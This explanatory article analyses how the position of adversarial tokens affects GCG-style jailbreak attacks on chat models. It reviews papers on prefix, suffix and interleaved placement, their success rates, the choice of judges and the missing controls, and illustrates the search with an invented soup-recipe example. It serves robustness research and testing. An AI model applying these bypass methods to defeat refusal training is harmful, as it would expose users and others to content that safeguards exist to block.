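# Token position in adversarial robustness tests of large language models

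## What a suffix attack is and why tests use it

A large language model is a program that reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them further to refuse some requests, and researchers test how well the refusals hold up against deliberate attempts to bypass them. In one widely used automated test, a search program adds a string of tokens, called adversarial tokens, to a request that the model should refuse, and keeps changing the string until the model complies. Adversarial tokens usually go at the end of the request, as a suffix, but they can also go at the front or in the middle. Two studies from 2026 found that their position changes how often the attack works.

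### Refusals, jailbreaks and scores

Language models learn from large amounts of web text, some of it harmful. Developers then train them to refuse dangerous requests, using examples of good replies and human ratings of the models' own replies. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply despite this training. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often asking the model to play a character with no rules.

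A chatbot's software wraps the user's text in a chat template before passing it to the model. The model receives, in order, a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, and markers that close the turn and open the model's reply. An attacker who is an ordinary user controls only the user's text, so the closing markers still follow a suffix placed at the end of it.

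Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read replies, as is usual with commercial chatbots. They can still search for a string on an open model and then try it on the closed one, which researchers call transfer.

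The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which the attack gets the model to comply. The person or program that decides whether a reply complies is called the judge. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that made suffix attacks standard, counted an attack as successful when the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, and noted that deciding this may require a human. A simpler judge looks for stock phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal", and counts an attack as successful if none of them appears in the reply. This rule counts a polite change of subject as a success and a fully compliant answer containing the word "illegal" as a failure.

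Many newer studies have another language model judge the replies. This is fast, but Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) warn in *Adversarial Tokenization* that such judges often miss replies that neither refuse nor properly answer. They instead scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which rates each one from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that are relevant to the request.

### How GCG finds a suffix

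Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that needs white-box access. The attacker first picks a target reply, normally the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The idea is that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. The restatement matters because, with "Sure" alone as the target, the attack could settle on a string that only changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

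GCG then looks for adversarial tokens that make the target reply likely. It measures progress with a loss, the negative log probability of the target reply given the whole prompt:

loss = −log p(target reply | prompt)

The probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. A lower loss means the model is more likely to begin its answer the way the attacker wants.

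Testing every possible replacement for every adversarial token would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which ones to test. For each adversarial token, it estimates how each replacement from the vocabulary would change the loss and shortlists those that should lower it most. Because these estimates are rough, GCG then draws a random batch of single-token replacements from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting prompt to get the exact loss, and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. It then repeats the process from that prompt.

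A toy example with invented numbers shows one update. Suppose a restaurant has trained its chatbot to keep a soup recipe private. The request is "Share the soup recipe", the target reply is "Sure, here is the soup recipe", and the three adversarial tokens start as "lamp lamp lamp".

| Adversarial tokens | Probability of target reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| lamp lamp lamp (current) | 0.010 | 4.61 |
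| river lamp lamp | 0.008 | 4.83 |
| lamp cup lamp | 0.020 | 3.91 |
| lamp lamp green | 0.012 | 4.42 |

GCG keeps "lamp cup lamp" and computes new gradients for the next round. The word "river" was also on the shortlist, but the exact trial showed that it made the suffix worse.

In the original experiments, the string had 20 tokens, each shortlist held 256 replacements, each batch held 512 trials, and the search ran for 500 steps, so one complete run used 256,000 trial prompts. When Zou and colleagues searched separately for each request, they reached an ASR of 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open chat models. They also searched for a universal suffix, a single string meant to work on many requests. A suffix found by searching over 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2.

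An older method called AutoPrompt reached only 35% on that last test. It works much like GCG, but at each step it chooses in advance which token to change, while GCG considers all of them. The freedom to choose where to make a change therefore improved results considerably, even within the suffix.

GCG can change tokens anywhere in the prompt, not only in a suffix, because it takes as input a list of the tokens it may change. In a second set of experiments that aimed to make the model print one exact string, Zou and colleagues included no separate request and used adversarial tokens for the entire user turn.

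For ordinary requests, researchers had practical reasons to append the string. Appending leaves the user's wording intact, and a universal string has to attach to requests of any length, which is awkward if it must go after, say, the seventh word. Both reasons would also justify a prefix. But searching for a suffix takes less computation, because the results for the text before it can be stored and reused.

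Later work mostly kept the suffix placement. For instance, in *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) investigated which tokens of a GCG suffix the attack could do without, but they never moved the suffix.

### Naming the places in a prompt

Talking about position takes a little vocabulary. Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, call any point where tokens can go in a slot. A request of L tokens has L + 1 slots: one before the first token, one after the last, and one in each gap. If each word of the soup request is one token, then L is 4 and there are five slots, numbered here in brackets:

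(0) Share (1) the (2) soup (3) recipe (4)

With A, B and C standing for three adversarial tokens, the main placements look like this:

| Placement | Slots used | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0 | A B C Share the soup recipe |
| Infix | 2 | Share the A B C soup recipe |
| Suffix | 4 | Share the soup recipe A B C |
| Interleaved | 0, 2 and 3 | A Share the B soup C recipe |

Prefixes, infixes and suffixes keep the adversarial tokens together in one block. Interleaved placement spreads them over several slots, so the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of tokens. In the soup request, a block of three tokens can go in five places, but there are 35 arrangements if the tokens may separate but must stay in order. For a request of 20 tokens and an attack of 20 tokens, the block has 21 possible places, while interleaving allows about 138 billion arrangements.

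The tokens also have an optimised position, where they sat while the search was choosing them, and a test position, where they sit when the judge scores the reply. In a standard GCG test, both are the end. But a tester can paste a finished suffix unchanged in front of the request and score the result, which measures whether an existing string still works after being moved. Running the whole search again with the tokens at the front measures how good an attack that position allows. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports both tests, and its results make sense only if the reader distinguishes the two positions.

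### Where earlier attacks put their tokens

Researchers were choosing between the start and the end of a text before today's chatbots existed. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) always added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph that a question-answering system had to read. They called this placement "somewhat arbitrary".

They then trained a system on paragraphs with such sentences, and its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) under the attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the sentence to the beginning and changed the set of fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2. Jia and Liang suggest that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Because they changed two things at once, the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from position. It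 is still an early example of a defence that worked mainly against the exact form of attack used in training.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) defined their attack as tokens added to "the front or end of an input". They used a gradient search from the same family as GCG to find triggers, short strings that pushed a model towards a chosen output whatever text came with them. Adding three words to the front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

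Wallace and colleagues also took triggers optimised for the front of a paragraph and tested them at the end. Many still worked, and the success rate of the trigger for "why" questions rose from 31.6% to 37.4%. The test set had only 155 "why" questions, so the gain is about nine questions. This small result shows that a string can work better at a position other than the one it was optimised for.

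Attacks published after the GCG paper in 2023 vary in where they place the adversarial text. Two from that year, both named *AutoDAN*, put it at opposite ends of the request. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) start from handwritten jailbreaks and vary them with a genetic algorithm, using GCG's loss to select which variants to keep. They place the jailbreak before the request. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) build a readable suffix after the request, one token at a time. Neither team tested the effect of position separately, and the methods differ in so many other ways that comparing their scores would not show whether position matters.

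Research on defences considered more than suffixes. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) set out three threat models, which define what an attacker may do. In the first, the attacker adds a suffix. In the second, the attacker inserts a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, and in the third, scatters single tokens through it. The researchers designed a defence for all three, though they said they knew of no existing attack of the third kind.

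Tests on classifiers, which sort text instead of replying to it, have also varied the position of the adversarial tokens. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a GCG test on a film-review classifier, with ten adversarial tokens at each of three positions. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 97% of the time at the end of the text, 58% at a point 90% of the way through, and 26% at the front. The middle position was taken from a 2024 study by Howe and colleagues. The suffix was the strongest position tried on this classifier, which gives some support to the practice of attacking from the end.

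Eddoubi and colleagues call token position "underexplored", which seems right for GCG-style attacks on chat models. The papers that improved on these attacks kept the default position without checking whether it was the best. The description would be wrong for adversarial text in general, because Jia and Liang had flagged the choice of position in 2017 and Wallace and colleagues had measured its effect in 2019.

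The default position matters for a test because the threat models of Kumar and colleagues are nested. Every suffix attack is a block attack whose block comes last, and every block attack is a scattered attack whose tokens are adjacent. An attacker who may use any position can therefore still use the suffix, and can do at least as well as an attacker limited to it.

Attackers who can try several positions may do better if different positions work on different requests. Suppose a suffix succeeds on four requests out of ten and a prefix on three, with two requests in common. The separate success rates are 40% and 30%, but an attacker who can try both positions succeeds on five requests, or 50%. Zou and colleagues found a similar gain from trying different strings rather than different positions. Against GPT-4, their best single suffix had an ASR of 34.5%, which rose to 46.9% when they counted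 a request as a success if any of their suffixes worked. Part of any such gain comes from having more attempts.

The prefix may also break nothing the suffix missed, in which case the suffix score was accurate. A score measured at one position is a lower bound on what an attacker who can choose the position can achieve, and a test that uses only the suffix cannot show how large the gap is, if there is one.

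## Moving an attack from the end of the prompt to the front

In February 2026, Eddoubi and colleagues published a comparison of GCG attacks at the start and end of the request on five open chat models. Allowing both positions raised the attack success rate by at least 16 percentage points over the usual suffix test on one model, but did not raise it on another. When attack strings were transferred from one model to another, changing their position sometimes raised the success rate much more. The largest of these increases were all on Vicuna, and the experiment lacks a control that would help explain them.

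### Two searches and four tests per request

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from AdvBench, so each request counts for one percentage point in every result. AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues compiled for the original GCG paper. The models were DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B v1.5, each with about seven billion parameters.

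They ran two versions of GCG on each model. The standard version searched for tokens to place after the request, and the other searched for tokens to place before it, with the same objective. They then tested each finished string both before and after the request, which gave four configurations per request.

The paper gives two scores for each kind of string. The first counts successes at the optimised position only. The second, labelled "Both", counts a request if the string works in at least one of the two positions. The paper does not score moved strings separately, so its figures show how many additional requests succeeded after the string was moved, but not how many would have succeeded with the moved string alone.

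The models generated replies of up to 512 tokens with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. The same prompt should therefore produce the same reply each time, so the extra successes cannot come from sampling a second reply to an unchanged prompt. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. A reply that contained prohibited content but did not directly fulfill the request scored 4.

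### Results on the model the tokens were made for

With white-box access, the results were as follows.

| Model | Prefix search, tested at front | Prefix search, either end | Suffix search, tested at end | Suffix search, either end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

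When each string stayed where GCG had optimised it, suffixes succeeded more often than prefixes on four of the five models, though on DeepSeek the difference was a single request. On Qwen, prefixes had a success rate of 60% and suffixes 45%. An evaluator who had to use one position for all five models would do reasonably well testing only suffixes, but would rate Qwen as considerably safer than it was.

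Moving a finished suffix to the front takes the least compute of any extra test, since it needs no new search. It found six requests that the suffix test had missed on Vicuna, one each on DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 2, and none on Mistral. The researchers found most of the missed requests on Qwen only when they ran the search again with the tokens in front.

Prefixes gained more from a move to the end. On Vicuna, prefixes failed on 17 requests, but the same tokens succeeded on 16 of those when moved to the end. On Mistral, the move succeeded on 9 of 29 failed requests. A string can therefore work better outside the position it was optimised for, as one of Wallace and colleagues' triggers did. One possible reason is that GCG optimises only for the likelihood of a compliant reply's opening, while the judge scores the whole reply.

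Two examples in the paper show that the four configurations can give different results. In one, a string optimised for the front failed there but succeeded at the end, while a string optimised for the end failed in both places. In the other, both strings failed at the end and succeeded at the front. When the string optimised for the end was moved to the front, the model's reply began with a question about what part of the string meant, but then complied with the request.

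### How much a suffix-only score leaves out

For each model, an attacker who ran both searches and tried both positions could score at least as high as the better of the two "either end" scores. The standard test therefore missed at least the difference between that score and the suffix-only score.

| Model | Suffix only | Best either-end score | Missed by at least | Possible range for all four configurations |
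|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% | 15% | 4 points | 15–27% |
| Qwen | 45% | 61% | 16 points | 61–100% |
| Mistral | 94% | 94% | 0 points | 94–100% |
| Llama 2 | 40% | 41% | 1 point | 41–77% |
| Vicuna | 91% | 99% | 8 points | 99–100% |

The last column gives a range because the paper does not list which requests each string won. Let P be the set of requests that the prefix-optimised strings won at either end, and S the set that the suffix-optimised strings won at either end. The number of requests won by at least one configuration, the union coverage, is

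|P ∪ S| = |P| + |S| − |P ∩ S|

and the overlap, |P ∩ S|, is unknown. On DeepSeek, P has 15 requests and S has 12. If all 12 are among the 15, an attacker with all four configurations wins 15 requests. If the two sets have nothing in common, the attacker wins 27. In general the union is at least as large as the larger set, and at most the sum of the two or 100, whichever is smaller.

The range is narrow for Vicuna and Mistral because one kind of string already succeeded on nearly every request. For Llama 2, the published totals don't answer the main question, because the standard test may have missed anywhere from 1 to 37 requests in every 100. A list of the requests each configuration succeeded on would settle this without new experiments.

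Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that tests at a fixed position overestimate robustness. The white-box results support this clearly on Qwen and more modestly on Vicuna and DeepSeek. They give little support on Llama 2 and none on Mistral, at least in the totals. Some of the gain also comes from having a second attempt.

### Results on other models

The researchers then tested each string on the four models it had not been optimised for. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the success rate (in per cent) at the string's own position, and the second is the rate when a success at either end of the prompt counts. The paper gives the second number and the gain, and the first is the difference between them.

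| Tokens found on | Optimised for | DeepSeek | Qwen | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Front | – | 0 → 1 | 25 → 37 | 0 → 1 | 53 → 60 |
| DeepSeek | End | – | 0 → 0 | 33 → 39 | 0 → 0 | 25 → 61 |
| Qwen | Front | 21 → 28 | – | 43 → 56 | 0 → 0 | 48 → 52 |
| Qwen | End | 19 → 27 | – | 34 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 52 |
| Mistral | Front | 3 → 12 | 0 → 1 | – | 0 → 0 | 52 → 61 |
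| Mistral | End | 11 → 13 | 1 → 1 | – | 0 → 0 | 19 → 63 |
| Llama 2 | Front | 13 → 20 | 0 → 1 | 36 → 43 | – | 54 → 61 |
| Llama 2 | End | 20 → 25 | 4 → 5 | 44 → 59 | – | 24 → 73 |
| Vicuna | Front | 9 → 14 | 1 → 1 | 25 → 31 | 0 → 0 | – |
| Vicuna | End | 10 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 34 → 44 | 0 → 0 | – |

The success rate rose most on Vicuna. Suffixes found on Llama 2 succeeded on 24% of requests when placed at the end of the prompt, the standard position, and on 73% when the researchers also tried them at the front.

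The gains on the other targets are much smaller. Almost no attacks transferred to Llama 2 or Qwen in either position, so changing the position made little difference. Using a second position added 6 to 15 points on Mistral and 2 to 9 on DeepSeek.

On DeepSeek, strings found on Qwen succeeded on about 20% of requests at the positions they were optimised for, roughly twice the rate of strings that GCG had optimised on DeepSeek itself. This is surprising because a search with full access to a model should normally beat strings borrowed from another one. Either the searches on DeepSeek went badly or much of the attack success rate on DeepSeek has little to do with the search.

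Other work makes the second explanation plausible. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, sent plain AdvBench requests, with no attack, to several of the same models. The safety classifier they used as a judge, Qwen3Guard, rated only 54.8% of DeepSeek's replies as safe, compared with 94.8% for Qwen and 99.8% for Llama 2. Qwen3Guard evidently applies a looser standard for success than a GPT-4 judge that accepts only a score of 5, since it found far more unsafe replies without an attack than GPT-4 found with one. Still, a model that often complies without an attack needs a no-attack baseline scored by the same judge. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of DeepSeek's 11% the adversarial tokens caused, if any.

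### What the front position does on Vicuna

The overall conclusion about transfer does not explain the results in the Vicuna column. Prefixes from the other four models succeeded at the front at nearly the same rate whichever model they came from (53%, 48%, 52% and 54% of requests). Suffixes from the same four models succeeded on 15% to 25% of requests at the end of the prompt, and moving them to the front raised their success rates by 36 to 49 percentage points.

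If GCG's search adapted the prefixes to the front position, they should succeed there more often than suffixes that GCG optimised for the end and that were then moved to the front. The published figures allow a partial check because they put bounds on a moved suffix's success rate at the front. That rate is at least the share of requests on which the suffix worked only after being moved, and at most the share on which it worked at either end.

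| Tokens found on | Prefixes at the front of Vicuna's prompt | Suffixes moved to the front |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 53% | 36–61% |
| Qwen | 48% | 37–52% |
| Mistral | 52% | 44–63% |
| Llama 2 | 54% | 49–73% |

In every row, the prefix score falls within the range for the moved suffixes. The results are therefore compatible with the position a string was optimised for making no difference on Vicuna, and with most of the effect coming from placing the string at the front. Perhaps any odd string in front of a request would make this model comply about half the time.

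Two controls would test this idea, but Eddoubi and colleagues report neither. One is the plain request with no added tokens. The other is the request with a random string of the same length as the optimised one, tested both at the front ("river cup green Share the soup recipe") and at the end. If random tokens at the front also succeeded on about half the requests, the rise from 24% to 73% would be evidence of a weakness in Vicuna and little evidence about whether optimised strings transfer.

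Results from another study make it unlikely that Vicuna would comply with these requests without the added text. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave a 7B Vicuna model plain AdvBench requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies, using a 1-to-5 judging method from the same source. The average score was 1.34. At most 8.5% of the replies could have scored 5, and only if all the others scored 1, because 1 + 4 × 0.085 = 1.34. The sample of requests differed, but the gap between 8.5% and about 50% is too large for that alone to explain, so something about the added text matters.

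Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) came closest to running the missing random-token control in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They added random characters to requests and tried each request 25 times. On the same version of Vicuna, again with greedy decoding, 41.3% of requests succeeded with nothing added. Counting a request as a success if any of the 25 tries worked, the rate was 51.1% with random characters at the front and 51.3% with them at the end. Position also made little difference on Llama 2, where the rates were 20.0% for the front and 18.9% for the end. On earlier versions of Mistral and Qwen, the rate was slightly higher for the end.

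Even with 25 tries, random characters at the front of a request gained only about 10 points, a sixth of the share that Vicuna had refused. If a single random string could break half of the refused requests, 25 strings should have broken far more than a sixth. This is evidence against the idea that any string at the front will work.

The comparison is loose, though. Vega and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, which has different requests and its own judge, and Vicuna complied with many of those requests from the start. The random strings were also short, at 5% of the length of the request. For a 200-character request, that is 10 characters, or perhaps nine tokens, while the original GCG experiments used 20 tokens. Doubling the length hardly changed the gains, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. Random characters also differ from the tokens GCG chooses, which can include whole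 words.

GCG strings may also share some general feature, such as fragments that read like instructions, that affects Vicuna when the string comes before the request. This explanation falls between "any text works" and "the optimisation transfers". Pairing each request with a string that GCG had found for a different request would help to test it. If mismatched strings worked as well as matched ones, the attack's success would not depend on the fit between string and request.

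Controls of this kind can change how a result is interpreted. Geh and colleagues study attacks that keep the text the same and change only how it is split into tokens. For an attack of this type, *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports unsafe replies on 40.0% of attempts when a search chose the split, 22.8% when the split was random, and none with the normal split. Without the random runs, a reader would have credited the search with the full 40 percentage points, although random splits alone produced more than half of that effect.

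The cause makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether Vicuna is safe. The prompts with tokens in front did get the model to comply, and a test with the tokens at the end missed most of those successes. The cause matters for predicting results on other models. If transferred attacks generally work better at the front, that is a reason to test transferred strings at both ends on every model. But the small gains on the other four targets fit better with a peculiarity of Vicuna, which would not justify expecting gains of 40 points elsewhere.

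### Limits of the comparison

Some of the difference between prefixes and suffixes may come from how the researchers ran the searches. They do not report the number of GCG steps, the length of the strings or whether they repeated any search from a different starting point. If they stopped the searches early, the position where GCG makes faster progress would look stronger than it is. With a longer search, the 15-point advantage for prefixes on Qwen could shrink or grow.

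All the results also depend on a single judge. The benchmark *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) applied several judges to the same attacks, and the success rate of GCG on a 7B Vicuna model ranged from 10% to 91% depending on the judge. The choice of judge should affect comparisons between positions less than absolute scores, because the same judge rated both positions. The judge could still skew the comparison if a string at the front tends to produce a different style of reply, such as one that begins by discussing the string.

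The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about the systems people use now. The experiment does show that the end is not always the strongest position for GCG, because one clear exception is enough to show that. It covers only one attack, with the tokens in a single block at the front or the end. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test positions inside the request, and they name other positions and other attacks as future work.

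## Trying every insertion point in a prompt

In a paper presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Jeong and colleagues ran short searches at every insertion point in 50 requests, not just the start and the end. The suffix never gave the lowest loss, but luck alone could produce much of this pattern, so the scan is weaker evidence than it first appears. In longer attacks, they spread the adversarial tokens over several insertion points. This raised the success rate of plain GCG by 20 to 28 percentage points on three Llama models but by 6 points or less on three others.

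### The slot scan

The scan used 50 requests from AdvBench and one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each request, Jeong and colleagues put a block of five adversarial tokens in one slot at a time and ran GCG for 100 steps per slot. They called the slot with the lowest final loss the optimal slot for that request. These searches were smaller than a full GCG attack, which normally uses 20 tokens and 500 steps.

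For the request "Share the soup recipe", the scan would take five searches. AdvBench requests are longer. Kumar and colleagues counted the tokens in all 520 with the Llama tokenizer and found between 8 and 33 per request, with an average of 16.05. A typical request has about 17 slots, so scanning 50 requests takes roughly 850 searches.

The suffix was not the optimal slot for any of the 50 requests, and the optimal slot varied a lot between requests. Jeong and colleagues concluded that the suffix is often not the most vulnerable slot and that each request has its own weak points. The scan supports the first conclusion much better than the second.

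### How often the suffix would win by luck

GCG picks its trial replacements at random, so two searches at the same slot will usually end with different losses. Each request also has about 16 other slots, so the suffix would rarely rank first even if it were exactly as good as the others.

Suppose that all 17 slots in a request are equally good and that luck decides which search ends lowest. The suffix then wins one time in 17, or about 3 times in 50 requests. The chance that it never wins is

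(1 − 1/17)^50 ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. With 15 slots per request it would be 3%. The true figure for requests of mixed lengths is slightly below the one for 17 slots, because the suffix has better odds on short requests.

A result with a probability of 4% or 5% is mildly surprising, so the scan gives weak evidence that the suffix is worse than the average slot on this model. It gives much stronger evidence that the suffix is not especially good. If the suffix had a one in five chance of coming first on each request, it would win none of the 50 in only about one scan in 70,000. Zero wins in 50 would be unlikely if its win rate were above about 6%, which is roughly the rate for an average slot.

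Counting wins can still mislead, because a slot that came second on every request would also have no wins. A slot with steadier results than the others might have none either, since the lowest of many losses tends to come from a slot whose results vary more. The invented losses below, for two scans of the soup request, show how this can happen.

| Slot | First scan | Second scan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
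| 0 (prefix) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.45 |
| 4 (suffix) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.55 |

Slot 1 is best in the first scan and slot 3 in the second. The suffix is best in neither, but its average is the second best of the five.

### Whether each request has its own weakest slot

The example also shows the problem with the second claim. Even if all slots were equally good, the best-scoring slot would vary by chance from request to request. A scan would therefore find a wide spread of optimal slots whether or not requests have weak points of their own.

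The slot with the lowest loss will also look better than it is. Among 17 equally good slots with normally distributed noise, the lowest loss is on average about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. A plot comparing the best slot with the suffix would show a clear gap on nearly every request, even if the slots were equally good.

Repeating the searches would show whether the differences between slots are due to chance. If they are, a second scan would find the same best slot as the first on only about 3 of the 50 requests. Agreement on 20 or 30 would show that the requests do have weak slots. Jeong and colleagues report no repeated searches at each slot in the scan, but they did find that slots that received more of the model's attention tended to end with lower losses, which is some evidence that the differences are real.

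Repeating the search at each slot would be feasible. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes per model, using 100 random seeds for each of 100 requests to get stable measurements. Ten searches at every slot in the scan would total about 8,500, and each would be short.

The scan also measured only the loss, which depends on the opening of the reply, and no judge checked the rest. This matters more for slots inside the request, because tokens placed there can split a word or separate words that belong together. If the tokens turn "soup" into "so cup up", the model may agree to share a recipe even though the request no longer makes clear which one.

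The 100-step searches may have favoured slots where GCG makes quick progress, and the best slot after 100 steps may not be the best after 500. In the same paper's full attacks on this model, successful suffix searches took 138 steps on average, so a 100-step scan would stop before many of them finished.

This is consistent with the results of Eddoubi and colleagues, who found that suffixes outperformed prefixes on Llama 2 by 40% to 35%. They did not test the 15 or so slots in between, one of which could work better than the suffix.

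### Spreading the tokens over several slots

The main experiment tested whether interleaving adversarial tokens with the prompt jailbreaks the model on more requests than adding them as a suffix. Jeong and colleagues' method, SlotGCG, uses the model's attention to estimate each insertion slot's influence, assigns more adversarial tokens to slots with higher estimates, and then searches for which tokens to use in the usual way.

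The tests covered six open chat models, with 50 AdvBench requests and up to 500 steps per search. A search stopped early if GPT-4 judged that a reply complied with the request. People then checked the replies GPT-4 had accepted, and the main scores count only those that passed. Each request accounts for two percentage points of a score.

For plain GCG, the results were as follows.

| Model | Suffix | Interleaved | Gain |
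|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% | 78% | 20 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 82% | 26 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 86% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 68% | 0 points |

The gains on the Llama models are 10 to 14 extra requests out of 50. The gain on Vicuna is three requests, which could be due to chance.

The interleaved searches also succeeded in far fewer steps on the Llama models. The average fell from 138 to 41 on Llama-2-7B and from 79 to 19 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Vicuna and Qwen, where successful suffix searches already took fewer than 30 steps, the average rose very slightly.

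The researchers repeated the comparison with four other attacks. Three are variants of GCG: AttnGCG and GCG-Hij, which also steer the model's attention, and I-GCG, which can change several tokens in one step. The fourth, GBDA, is an older gradient-based method that was much weaker on most of these models. Interleaved placement scored higher than the suffix on every Llama model with GCG and all four of these attacks. On the other three models, interleaving changed the scores of GCG and its variants by between −6 and +6 points.

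The paper's headline figure is a 14-point average gain across GCG and its three variants, but the gain averaged 27 points on the Llama models and about zero on the others.

### Why some models showed no gain

This is partly because the experiment stopped each search once GPT-4 accepted a reply. On Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen, GPT-4 had already accepted a reply to the plain suffix attack for 94% to 98% of requests, so better placement could raise that count by at most three requests on any of these models.

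The Qwen score then fell to 68% because the human reviewers rejected many of the replies that GPT-4 had accepted. The same happened with interleaved tokens. The searches stopped too early, so the two equal scores do not show that position makes no difference on Qwen.

Eddoubi and colleagues did find a difference on that model, where prefixes beat suffixes by 15 points under a stricter scoring rule. On Llama 2, they gained almost nothing by trying both ends of the request, while Jeong and colleagues gained 28 points by interleaving. Neither study found a gain over the suffix on Mistral, though they used different versions of the model. Both found a modest gain on Vicuna.

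The simplest explanation that reconciles the Llama 2 results is that the useful insertion points are inside the request. Other explanations are possible, because interleaving moves the adversarial tokens away from the end and also breaks up both the block of tokens and the request. Breaking up the request might make a refusal less likely regardless of which tokens are added.

Two extra conditions would help separate these effects: a single block of 20 tokens at the best slot inside the request, and 20 tokens spread over randomly chosen slots. Jeong and colleagues tried random slots in a preliminary experiment and reported that, in successful runs, the loss fell faster and further than with standard GCG. If they compared only the successful random runs with all of the suffix runs, the comparison would make random placement look better than it is. Their main results do not include random placement,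 so they cannot show how much choosing the slots adds beyond spreading the tokens out.

### Where the paper's tables disagree

The paper reports its human-checked scores in two tables, one in the main results and one in an appendix that lists them beside GPT-4's verdicts. Of the 60 scores, 16 differ between the tables.

For plain GCG, the main table and the appendix differ only in the interleaved score on Llama-2-7B (80% versus 82%). Nine of the differences are in AttnGCG scores. Three of the suffix scores in the main table (AttnGCG on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and I-GCG on Llama-3.1-8B) match the appendix's GPT-4 scores instead of its human-checked ones, so they are probably too high, which makes the gain from interleaving look smaller.

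One of the tables seems to list the Qwen scores under the wrong attacks. The main table's scores for AttnGCG, 68% and 72%, appear under GCG-Hij in the appendix, and the main table's scores for GCG-Hij, 82% and 86%, appear there under I-GCG. The main table also misstates the average for interleaved AttnGCG as 86.3%, when the six scores average 83.3%.

The next table shows how much these discrepancies matter. Each figure is the average gain from interleaved placement, in percentage points, over three models.

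| Attack | Llama models, main table | Llama models, appendix | Other models, main table | Other models, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 24.7 | 25.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AttnGCG | 44.7 | 54.0 | −1.3 | 4.0 |
| I-GCG | 26.0 | 30.7 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| GCG-Hij | 14.0 | 17.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| GBDA | 28.7 | 28.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 |

Both versions show large gains on the Llama models. On the other models, they show small gains for GCG and its variants. The individual AttnGCG and Qwen scores are too uncertain to rely on until the researchers correct the tables.

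### Transfer to closed models

Jeong and colleagues also tested transfer to closed models. They searched on Vicuna for one set of tokens that would work on 50 requests, then added the same tokens to 388 other requests, adjusting the slots to each request's length. They compared these tokens with a universal suffix, also found on Vicuna. GPT-4 judged the replies, this time without a human check.

These are the results for plain GCG, with the number of successful requests in brackets.

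| Model | Suffix | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1% (12) | 50.8% (197) |
| GPT-4o | 0% (0) | 1.8% (7) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% (5) | 2.1% (8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% (0) | 3.6% (14) |
| Vicuna-7B (used for the search) | 70.1% (272) | 63.4% (246) |

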